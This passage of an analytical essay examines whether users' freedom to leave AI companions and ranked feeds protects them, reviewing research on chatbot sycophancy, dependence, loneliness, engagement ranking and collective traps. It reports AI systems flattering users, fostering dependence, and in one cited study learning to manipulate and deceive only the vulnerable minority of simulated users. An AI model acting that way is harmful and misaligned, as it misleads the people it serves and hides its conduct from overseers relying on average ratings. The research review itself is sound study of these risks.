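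Using the person's later or earlier self as the judge creates different problems. Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. If the assistant is trained to maximise her final satisfaction, it may learn to soothe her worries about her health and order the fast food, leaving her truly satisfied. If a therapy chatbot is instead trained to give a user what he wanted at the start, it may keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that he would otherwise have questioned.

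Stopping the system from planning ahead doesn't solve the problem either. A recommender that considers only the next click will choose clickbait, while one that plans further ahead could account for the trust it would lose by doing so. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each one either permits influence that people might not want or makes the system too cautious to be useful.

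One of the cautious objectives sets a useful standard. Carroll and colleagues call a system's way of behaving unambiguously desirable if every version of the person the system could create would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. This permits influence that all the versions welcome, but in Bob's case only doing nothing passes, because the present Bob and the converted Bob disagree.

The same disagreement can arise in the exit model. Suppose the woman would have valued these evenings at 40 a year ago and now values them at 60, while her alternative is worth 50. The extra 20 points could be an error the app induced or a taste she has acquired. Nothing in the model determines which it is, so b has no definite value until someone chooses a standard for sound judgement.

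### Tests of a sound choice to stay

The simplest standard is whether the user approves of staying when she thinks about it now. It treats her as the authority on her own life, and it catches some failures, such as when a user keeps chatting despite wanting to stop. But an influence that changes her judgement can also produce her approval. Alice passes this test at the end of the story, though her situation would have horrified her at the beginning.

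A stricter standard is whether she would still approve after learning everything relevant about the system and how it influenced her. Salvi and colleagues tried this by telling people about the steering, and found that most who had kept their book still kept it. The test works well when a choice depends on a missing fact, but less well when influence has changed how a person weighs facts. Bob could learn exactly how the system converted him and be grateful for it. A user who trusts her companion more than her friends may take its side when she hears how the company trained it.

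Other philosophers look at how the preference came about. John Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, accepts that nobody is self-made, so a history of influence cannot by itself disqualify a preference. He asks whether the person resisted the desire's development when she paid attention to it, or would have resisted if she had paid attention. The answer counts only if nothing inhibited her self-reflection and that reflection was at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

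This condition on self-reflection covers a case that the other tests miss. If the companion has taught a user to distrust her own doubts, we can learn little from her failure to object. The weakness of Christman's test is that nobody can observe what she would have thought under better conditions. An investigator has to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether the company hid its aims or the companion discouraged her from talking to other people.

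Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) explains another way a preference can have a bad history. In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, because the fox's wants have unconsciously adjusted to what he can get. Learning to be content with what one has is different when the person chooses to do it.

A user of a companion app may adapt to a loss that the app helped to cause. Suppose she stays in so often that her friends stop inviting her, and the value of her best alternative falls from 50 to 38. An evening with the app is still worth 40. Staying is now the right choice, and she needs no bias or false belief to make it. She would pass both tests of endorsement, yet she is 10 points worse off than when she could still go out with her friends. Detecting this loss requires comparing her current options with her earlier ones.

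Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, doubt that such tests can rule out manipulation. They imagine an app called Breakthrough, which helps people question social expectations and live by goals they endorse on reflection. One user, Cordula, drops several old friends, whose friendship now seems merely conventional to her, and trains for a triathlon. She understands her reasons and approves of them, but Klenk and Hancock think the app has manipulated her.

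That intuition can be challenged because Cordula chose an app whose purpose was to change her in this way. Their more general point is harder to answer. If she endorses a choice, one can ask how she came to endorse it, then how she came to accept her reasons for endorsing it, and so on without end. Manipulation could enter at any stage. So no test of a choice's history can be complete, but an incomplete test can still detect a lot of manipulation.

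Carroll and colleagues' standard suggests a way to use these tests together. If the woman before she used the app and the woman now would both choose it over no app, there is little reason to doubt her choice. If they disagree, her present contentment is not enough to remove the doubt, and how she changed deserves a closer look. Disagreement doesn't show that the change was bad, since people also outgrow old opinions.

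### Friends, teachers and good arguments

Friends, teachers and good arguments also change people's judgement. A music course may teach someone to love what used to bore him, and a friend's advice may lead someone to end a marriage. If every change in judgement made exit an unreliable protection, the self-undermining argument would prove too much, because it would count against education and friendship as much as against chatbots.

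But the argument applies only to influence that makes staying look better than it is. Sound reasoning makes a person's estimate of staying more accurate. Carroll and colleagues make a related point about tutoring and therapy software, where changing the user may be the main purpose. The distinction between misleading influence and sound reasoning is correct but hard to apply, because people in a dispute about influence usually disagree about what is true.

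A more practical sign is whether people can still find out that the influence was wrong. A mathematics teacher changes how students judge a proof, and good students learn to catch the teacher's own mistakes. If an influence makes people less willing or able to check, that is a reason not to rely on their decision to stay.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case that tests this sign, in which a teacher manipulates a student into taking a class that improves her ability to reflect critically. By the end she can judge whether the class was worthwhile, and perhaps see how the teacher tricked her. Her freedom to leave the next class therefore protects her better than before. The trick may still have been wrong, since the sign concerns only whether the freedom to leave works as a check, not whether the teacher treated her properly.

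A doctor may rightly tell a patient in a manic episode not to trust his judgement about selling his house. A rule against ever lowering people's confidence in themselves would forbid this. The doctor's warning is accurate, applies for a limited period, and leaves the patient free to ask someone else. By contrast, an AI companion might make the sweeping claim that a user is hopeless at judging people and tell her to bring her problems to it instead.

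Leaving an abusive partner is a more difficult case. In the encyclopedia's example, a woman who has decided to leave is tempted to go back, and a friend uses a manipulative tactic to stop her from going back. The friend interferes with her judgement in the moment but supports a decision she made freely. Suppose a companion chatbot does the same. It may be right about the partner, and lowering her trust in him may protect her. If it also sends her to her sister or a shelter, other people can correct its mistakes. But if it encourages her to rely on it alone, it may help her leave her partner while making it harder for her to judge whether her relationship with the chatbot is also harmful.

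The sign also counts against some human relationships, including those with cult leaders and controlling partners. It should, since few people think a cult is harmless because its members could leave. A friend who begs a woman to stay at a party is usually different, even if he uses the same words as the companion. She has other friends to compare him with, and he will find out if she oversleeps and misses her train. A company that selects messages for their effect on session length may never learn how an extra hour harmed a user.

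Cordula's case is less clear. Her app repeatedly prompts her to question her goals, which should help her find mistakes. But the old friends she dropped might have told her that she was overdoing it, and she now has a theory about why their opinions don't count.

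## Evidence that chatbots change how users judge the chatbot and themselves

A user deciding whether to stay with a chatbot relies on her opinion of it, her confidence in her own views and her sense of how much she needs it. One conversation with an overly agreeable chatbot can improve her opinion of it and make her more confident that she is right. Evidence on whether people come to need a chatbot is more mixed, and most effects in the longer trials are small.

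### One conversation with a flattering chatbot

Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic if it flatters users or agrees with them more than it should. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One part of the test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had voted that the writers of these posts were in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

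They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel from the forum and read one reply from an AI. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to an AI that either endorsed or disapproved of the participant's actions.

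In the imagined quarrels, people who read an endorsement rated themselves 1.5 to 2 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and 1 to 1.5 points less willing to apologise or otherwise try to repair the relationship. In the live conversations, these differences shrank to about 1 point and half a point respectively. The live figures are the better guide, because people discussing their own quarrels know more about them and have something at stake. When writing to the other person, 75% of people apologised or admitted fault after disapproval, compared with 50% after endorsement.

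Participants thought better of the AI that endorsed them. They rated its replies 9–15% higher for quality, trusted it 6–9% more, and rated their likelihood of returning with similar questions 13% higher. They often described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

Unlike gaslighting, flattery makes a person surer of herself, but the chatbot may only have repeated her own view back to her. Suppose the woman with the companion app complains that her friends were cold to her last week. If the companion agrees, she may become more certain that they were and fonder of the app, and both changes would make her more likely to spend another evening at home.

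In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those who were told it was an AI trusted the source less and rated its advice lower, but the flattery changed their view of the quarrel just as much.

These experiments had no neutral condition, so the one-point difference in the live chats could have arisen partly because the disapproving chatbot made people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues considered neutral replies but found that readers often took them as mild approval.

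### Flattery compared with neutrality

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) built a more neutral chatbot by using a second model call to remove validating language from each reply. They assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

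The sycophantic version left people no more certain of their views than the neutral one did, but more certain than the challenging one did. This suggests disapproval accounts for some of the difference Cheng and colleagues found, although the two teams measured certainty differently. In a separate test with 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation did not make them blame the other person in a conflict more than a neutral conversation did.

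Flattery had a clearer effect on how people compared the chatbot with their friends and family. Both groups were more inclined to ask someone close to them for advice than the chatbot, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group. That group also rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, though they spent just as much time with other people.

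A 0.2-point change would sway only someone already close to undecided about going out, but it does make the alternative to the chatbot look worse. In another of the team's experiments, 592 people discussed a personal problem with one of the chatbots. Those who got the sycophantic one expected it to take more effort to get a friend, partner or relative to understand them, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough.

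Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three chatbot styles without labels and pick the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Feeling understood is a sensible thing to want from a conversation, so their choice was not obviously a mistake.

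In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) found a similar pattern in a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini. They gave it instructions that made it more or less sycophantic and tested how it responded when a simulated user kept pressing a wrong answer. The version told to put accuracy first ended with the right answer on 81.9% of questions, the default version on 59.6%, and the most sycophantic on 8.7%. Then 200 people discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. They trusted the accuracy-first version less than the default (3.73 versus 4.26 on a five-point scale) and found it less respectful and less satisfying.

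Participants never saw the accuracy test, so they were not knowingly choosing wrong answers, and the accurate version may just have been more brusque. Three other results count against a strong effect of flattery. Making the model more sycophantic than its default did not raise its ratings, and people changed their opinions about equally often and exchanged about the same number of messages with every version. Participants' confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accurate version and 3.6% with the default, so the accurate version may have made people question themselves more, but the evidence for an overall difference between versions was borderline.

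A chatbot can also make people too certain without saying anything false. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to work out a hidden rule, which was that numbers had to be even. People who saw random examples of the rule discovered it 29.5% of the time, nearly five times as often as people who used an unmodified chatbot. The unmodified chatbot had the same effect as one instructed to confirm the user's guess.

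Suppose a user thinks a hidden rule is equally likely to be "multiples of four" or "even numbers". She guesses "multiples of four", and the chatbot offers 8, 12 and 20 because they fit her guess. Half of all even numbers are multiples of four, so if the examples came from the hidden rule, each would be twice as likely under her guess as under "even numbers". Three examples therefore multiply her odds by eight, raising her belief from 50% to 89%. Her only mistake is to assume that the chatbot drew its examples from the hidden rule. A user who asks a companion chatbot whether her friends have been neglecting her can make the same mistake if it reminds her only of occasions that fit her suspicion.

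### Wanting a chatbot more while liking it less

Psychologists distinguish liking something (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the drive to seek or continue it). The two usually go together, but people can come to want something more while enjoying it less. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether chatbots can cause this.

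Researchers used a steering vector, an adjustment to a model's internal activity that turns one trait up or down, to run Llama-3.1-70B at five settings, from cold and formal to very warm. The trait was relationship-seeking, which covers humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of personal interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to one setting, and to either personal topics or government policy, for a conversation of five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

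In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the versions that avoided a relationship. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging than they had at first and the others more engaging. They never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful than the others.

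Desire for the AI did not fade in the same way. People who used a relationship-seeking version felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and afterwards their stated intention to seek AI companionship was also about 6 points stronger. Their sadness at endings grew over the month, while their sense that the AI understood them declined. But most of the growth in sadness came in the last week, when everyone was about to lose daily access, which may partly explain it.

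Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by how their liking and wanting of the AI changed over time. Both rose for 45% of people and fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the AI more without wanting it more, and 23% wanted it more while liking it less. They call this last pattern a signal of dependency, and estimate that relationship-seeking AI produced it in one extra person for every 23 who used it, or one in 11 when the conversations were also personal. "Dependency" is a strong word for two trends over four weeks, and nobody received a diagnosis. The pattern still matters for the decision to leave, because some people's urge to continue is a poor guide to how much they will enjoy continuing.

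Warmth had no measurable effect on people's wellbeing. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a plausible range of 0.05 standard deviations either way. A user who keeps chatting for five to ten minutes a day without benefit loses little time, but someone who talks to a companion for two hours a night loses much more.

In the trial, relationship-seeking versions of the AI also moved people's view of it by about 14 points from "tool" towards "friend", and raised their belief that AI systems are really conscious by about 5 points. Labelling the chatbot as an AI would not correct either change.

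### Loneliness and the sense of needing a chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The trial randomly assigned 981 people to a chatbot that used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Neither the format nor the type of conversation significantly changed people's loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use of it. But people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on these measures, whichever version they had.

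Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so heavy use may have made them lonelier, loneliness may have led them to use it more, or something else, such as a bad month, may have caused both. The trial also cannot show whether using a chatbot is better or worse than not using one, because every participant had one.

Observational studies have the same difficulty. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. People who increased their use of social chatbots later reported more emotional isolation on a single question, and people who felt less connected on a broader measure of social connection later used chatbots more. HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* describes a study in which users of the companion app Replika rated their relationship with their companion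 as closer than any human relationship except one with a family member. The app may have caused that closeness, or people without close friends may be more likely to keep using it.

In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked a randomly chosen half of a sample of 12,365 French adults to hold at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. Compared with those who carried on as usual, this group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and lower in mood, and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that they nevertheless enjoyed the conversations. A user who judges a chatbot by how pleasant its conversations are would therefore miss the harm.

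This is the best evidence that ordinary chatbots can leave people worse off, but it has two weaknesses. With so many participants, even small changes can be statistically significant. And the comparison group had no daily task, so dwelling on personal matters every day could have caused some of the harm, with or without an AI. Louis Fréget told Osmonbekov that AI conversations may sometimes prolong rumination.

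A smaller trial did give its comparison group a task. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes how Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues had 296 first-year students spend two weeks texting a fellow student, chatting with a caring chatbot called Sam, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a person and by about 2% among those who used the chatbot, no more than among those who kept a journal. The chatbot did ease negative mood, and nothing suggested that it made students lonelier.

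De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) tested a friendly, empathetic chatbot in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. According to Knowledge at Wharton, one 15-minute conversation with it reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person. Daily conversations for a week also helped. Participants had expected less relief than they got, according to Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a business school's account of the research. People can therefore undervalue a companion as well as overvalue it.

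Short-term relief and long-term harm could both be real. De Freitas and colleagues measured loneliness soon after conversations, while the French trial measured it after a month in which people had spent less time with others. The participants also differed. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author of the student trial, points out that students have many chances to meet people, and that companions may do more for isolated groups such as elderly adults.

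The table shows which findings in the longer trials came from random assignment.

| Trial | What chance decided | Effect of the assignment | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks | Sycophantic, neutral, challenging or no AI | Sycophancy slightly lowered satisfaction with social life | Whether the effects grow after three weeks |
| Kirk and colleagues, four weeks | How relationship-seeking the AI was, the topic, and whether it had memory | Warmth increased attachment but not wellbeing | Effect of a month's use against one session, since chance did not decide who joined which study |
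| Fang and colleagues, four weeks | Text or voice, and type of conversation | None detected | Whether heavy use causes loneliness and dependence, which only correlated with it |
| Fréget and colleagues, 28 days | A request for daily personal AI conversations | More loneliness and isolation | Whether the AI or the daily reflection caused it |
| Li and colleagues, two weeks, in UBC News | Texting a person, a chatbot or a journal | Only texting a person beat the journal for loneliness | Effects on more isolated people |

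### How training on approval produces flattery

Developers commonly train chatbots on people's judgements of their replies. People pick the better of two replies or click thumbs-up, and the developer uses many such judgements to build a scoring system. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. This can produce flattery even if nobody asks for it, because people tend to prefer it and the score doesn't record why.

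Training can also turn raters' slight preference for flattery into consistent flattery by the model. Suppose raters prefer the flattering reply in 55% of comparisons. A common scoring method sets the difference between two replies' scores to the logarithm of the odds, here ln(55/45), or about 0.2. Although this gap is small, a model that only maximised its score would give the flattering reply every time. Developers usually limit how far training can change a model and also reward other qualities, so real models don't flatter this consistently.

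In an extreme case, Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom responded well to manipulation. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else, so average ratings would hardly reveal the problem in a deployed system.

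Research on real users supports parts of this account. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations that users had rated, looking for ones that could weaken people's control over their own beliefs and decisions. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this received thumbs-up more often than the average conversation. Nobody could observe how the same users would have rated a safer reply, so they might have liked one just as well. But a developer who trained on those ratings without a correction would reward the risky conversations.

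The timing of the ratings also matters. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, warmth gave chatbots an 11-point advantage after the first conversation, but most of it had gone a month later. A developer who collected ratings only after the first conversation would have missed this decline. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and relationship-seeking rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was warmer than the neutral setting in their experiment and not far from the level at which attachment peaked.

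This evidence doesn't prove that approval ratings caused the trend, since companies may also write warmth into a model's instructions. People in Kirk and colleagues' trial disliked the warmest setting, and Naveed and Fain's participants didn't give higher ratings for extra sycophancy. These ratings suggest that training on average approval would produce moderate flattery, which is harder to notice than the extreme kind. A system that adapts to each person could go further with the few who respond well to more.

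### Whether flattered users stay longer

Most of these experiments measured what people said they would do. The participants in Cheng and colleagues' study expected to return to the flattering chatbot, but nobody checked whether they did. An experiment that randomly gave users a flattering or neutral version and then counted who cancelled or switched would directly test whether flattery affects users' decisions to leave. No 2026 study appears to have done this.

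The indirect evidence is weak, and some of it points the other way. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, about 16% of the people assigned to a chatbot did not complete all the sessions, and this share did not differ significantly between the sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions. Participants received a bonus for finishing, which may have mattered more to them than the chatbot's manner. After the student trial ended, those who had texted a person were the most likely to keep up the routine, followed by the chatbot users and then the journal writers. That is encouraging, because texting a person had also worked best for loneliness, and nobody had warned the students off the chatbot.

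Some users recognise when a chatbot is flattering them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed comments about ChatGPT and found complaints that its praise had become meaningless because the chatbot would validate any position. Other users valued the validation, and one said it had improved her mental health.

Users can notice a chatbot's flattery and still find it appealing. For *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, Hiniker, Chen and colleagues collected chat logs and interviews from users of several chatbots. One woman told her AI boyfriend that she gave up on things easily, and it described this as knowing her limits. She came to see backing down as a smart way to protect herself. Another user, who had apparently cancelled once already, knew what made returning tempting but still felt tempted, writing to ChatGPT, "i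 hate how you frickin seduce me into thinking of resubscribing to you."

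## What continued use shows about what users want

Companies usually assume that a returning customer is satisfied. If someone renews her chatbot subscription while complaining that the chatbot seduced her into it, the company's figures count the renewal as a success and omit the complaint. This way of inferring what people want from what they do is called revealed preference. It also underlies the usual reply to people who think a product harms its users, which is that the users could have left. Researchers have tested this reasoning longest on recommender systems, the software that decides which posts or videos each person sees. They have found that many people use services that rely on this software more than they want to, and that some would prefer the service not to exist, even though they judge its value to them quite accurately.

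### How a feed ranks posts by engagement

A feed ranked by engagement estimates how likely the user is to react to each post in various ways, combines those estimates into a score, and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. Twitter's system in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of reaction, such as retweeting, replying or staying on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023).

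Suppose a simple ranking formula gives one point for a like and ten for a reply. A friend's holiday photo with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.3. An insulting political post with a 2% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply scores 0.52, so it appears first. These weights are invented for illustration. The user may reply because the post made her furious, but her reply would still count toward showing her more posts like it.

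In Twitter's internal tests, people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed than with a chronological one. Milli and colleagues checked whether people also preferred the tweets in the ranked feed. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets in the ranked feed of each of 806 American users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and, for each one, said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

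Overall, users liked the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked the political tweets that the algorithm picked less than the chronological political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations. The ranked tweets were also angrier and more hostile to the other political side, and left readers feeling worse about that side. Extra time on the site therefore went with slightly more satisfaction on average, but a company that looked only at time would have missed that its choice of political tweets was making the feed worse in users' view.

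Asking people what they want has drawbacks too. When Milli and colleagues rebuilt each user's feed from the tweets that user had rated highest, anger and hostility fell, but mostly because the new feed dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so a platform choosing from millions might do better.

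### Impulse and reflection

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that even a company that cared only about its users' happiness could mistake continued use for a sign that they want more. They compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and kindly refills it. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loves chips or hopes somebody will take the bowl away.

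Kleinberg and colleagues' model divides the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. When an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, taking into account that impulse will sometimes win. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as what the user really wants.

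Let p be the chance that an item triggers the impulsive self, and q the chance, after each item, that the reflective self would still get value from another. Each item is worth v on average until the reflective self has had enough, and nothing after that. Each item also takes time worth W elsewhere. On average, the user sees 1/(1 − q) worthwhile items, then p/(1 − p) more on impulse alone. Her expected gain from a visit is therefore (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p).

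The table works this out for v = 2 and W = 1, with invented values of p and q.

| Chance of impulse (p) | Chance of wanting more (q) | Items per visit | Gain per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | None, because a visit would last 29 items | None, because a visit would cost her 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 21 | 19 |

As the content gets more compulsive, visits grow from 11 items to 19, and the company's figures keep improving until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey", and note that people who announce they are deleting an account are often the platform's heaviest users. Session length alone would hardly distinguish this platform from one whose content stays worthwhile for longer, where visits last 21 items but the user gains 19 points instead of 1.

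In this model, the freedom to leave protects the user only once a visit is worth less than nothing to her. With no impulsive scrolling, she would gain 10 points per visit. At p = 0.9 she gains only 1, but she still opens the app because 1 is better than the 0 she would get by staying away. A company can therefore take away nearly all of her gain without losing her as a user.

One can object that the reflective self is not always the better judge. Someone who means to read only serious news may still be glad afterwards that she watched an otter video. Kleinberg and colleagues partly accept this objection, since in their model content that appeals to impulse can also be good for the user.

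### Limits that people set for themselves

If people scroll more than they want to, some of them should be willing to pay for help stopping. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tested this in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults. Participants installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers let a randomly chosen group set daily time limits for each app on their phones. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, and in most cases users could not override a limit immediately, whereas the tools built into phones let them do so.

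Nobody received a reward for setting a limit, but 78% of the group set limits tight enough to restrict their use and still had them in the final weeks. The group's use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks, which suggests that they did not want all of their scrolling.

Allcott and colleagues also offered some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They used the apps 56 minutes a day less while the payments lasted, 19 minutes less over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Using the apps less therefore made people want them less later, as happens with a habit.

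Combining both results in an economic model, the researchers estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or about 48 minutes a day. That is more than twice the 22-minute reduction measured with the limits, because excess use one day also strengthens the habit that drives use the next. Unlike that measurement, the 48-minute estimate depends on assumptions such as how quickly habits fade.

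Most participants understood their own habits fairly well. Those without limits or payments underestimated their future use by only about 6 minutes a day. Participants also correctly predicted that using the apps less for a few weeks would reduce their later use, but they hardly acted on this. Those who knew that payments were coming could have made things easier by cutting down early, but they cut down only 12% as much as the model predicts for someone who fully takes habits into account. This knowledge had little effect on what people did, which counts against a safeguard that relies on informing them.

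People also differ widely around the average. In the policy brief *Digital addiction* (2026), Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Two people who each spend an hour on Instagram may therefore differ in whether they wanted to spend that time there.

People can overuse a service and still be better off with it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs each person about $4.62 over three weeks, while estimates of a single platform's value to American users range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. Continued use can be decent evidence that someone values a service even if it is poor evidence that she wants to use it as much as she does.

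These figures come from volunteers in the first year of the pandemic, before short videos took over many feeds. The surveys also helped people set limits that matched their own ideal, and a limit they had to find in a settings menu would probably do less. But the estimated share of unwanted use rises when the researchers adjust the sample to resemble American adults.

### Collective traps

A time limit is little help to someone who stays on a platform because everyone else is there. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues studied this among American college students in the summer of 2023, in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024). They asked TikTok or Instagram users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Students did best by answering honestly, because a computer set the offer and anyone who had asked for more than that got nothing.

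The researchers then described a larger study in which all participating students at the same university might deactivate together, and asked for two more valuations.

| Average answer for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to quit when the other students had also been asked to | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for all participating students, themselves included, to quit | $24 | $6 |

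The TikTok users would on average pay $24 for all of them to be rid of the app, even though their $55 would usually be read as showing that TikTok makes them better off. About 60% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users were willing to pay something to be rid of their platform collectively.

Both answers make sense if being left out is bad enough for students. If a campus without TikTok counts as $0 and we take the averages at face value, using TikTok along with everyone else is worth −$24 to a student. Quitting alone is $55 worse, or −$79. She therefore stays, and she is right to, because quitting alone is the worst of the three outcomes. The economists call this a product market trap and compare it to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off.

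This can happen without anyone being deceived, impulsive or mistaken. In the exit model's terms, the induced bias is zero, yet the user still ends up in a situation she would rather not be in. Telling her more about TikTok or making its cancel button bigger would not help, because she lacks a way to leave together with the others.

The $39 in the middle row complicates this account. If students stay mainly because they fear missing out, they should need little money to quit once their classmates have been asked to quit too. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that some people enjoy having what others lack. Students also have friends elsewhere who would have stayed on the platform.

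A general dislike of phones or technology companies might also have produced the negative valuations. The researchers checked this by running the same procedure with navigation apps such as Google Maps. Students also valued a collective shutdown of these apps differently from quitting alone, but on average they still wanted a large payment to accept it. Bursztyn and colleagues asked people who would rather live without their social media platform why they used it, and the most common answer was fear of missing out.

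Selection is the main weakness. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused may value the platforms more. But 39% of those who refused the Instagram experiment still said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed. The result is therefore good evidence that many students are in such a trap, but not that the average student is.

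The trap also gives companies an incentive to make it worse to be without their product. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Product market traps in social media* that a company can raise demand this way, for instance by widening the divide between people with accounts and people without. Its usage figures would then rise just as if it had improved the service.

### Switching the algorithm on and off

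Users who dislike how a platform ranks posts can sometimes stay and switch the ranking off, which is a small kind of exit. In a large study during the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw different political content, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. Ranking may have no influence on attitudes, or its influence may remain after the ranking stops.

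In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (*Nature*, 2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues studied switches in both directions between the algorithmic and chronological feeds on X, formerly Twitter. In the summer of 2023 they paid American users to spend about seven weeks on one of the two feeds, chosen at random. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about three quarters had started on the algorithmic feed, which was the default.

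Switching the algorithm on for people who had been using the chronological feed increased their engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and shifted their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, they became 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching it off for people who had been using the algorithmic feed changed these views by only 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. Party loyalty and hostility between parties did not change in either group.

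The researchers found a likely reason in the accounts people followed. The algorithm promoted conservative activists, and users who switched it on began to follow more of them. If those users had gone back to a chronological feed, about 60% more of its posts would have come from conservative accounts than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Users who switched the algorithm off kept following the accounts they already followed.

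So there is no sign that switching the algorithm off undoes what switching it on does. But Gauthier and colleagues tested the two changes on different groups, and people who had chosen the chronological feed may have been unusual in ways that also affected how they reacted to the algorithm. They were slightly older and better educated, for example. The difference between the two results remained after the researchers adjusted for such traits, though they accept that unmeasured ones, such as a desire for control, could explain some of it. They observed the political direction of the effect on X in 2023, and other platforms may have a different effect or none.

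If the explanation is right, it is a problem for revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show what they want. The algorithm influenced which accounts a user follows, so switching to a chronological feed of those accounts does not simply return her to her own choices. She can switch off the ranking and still be influenced by it, and no notice tells her which of her choices it prompted.

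### The right to a feed without profiling

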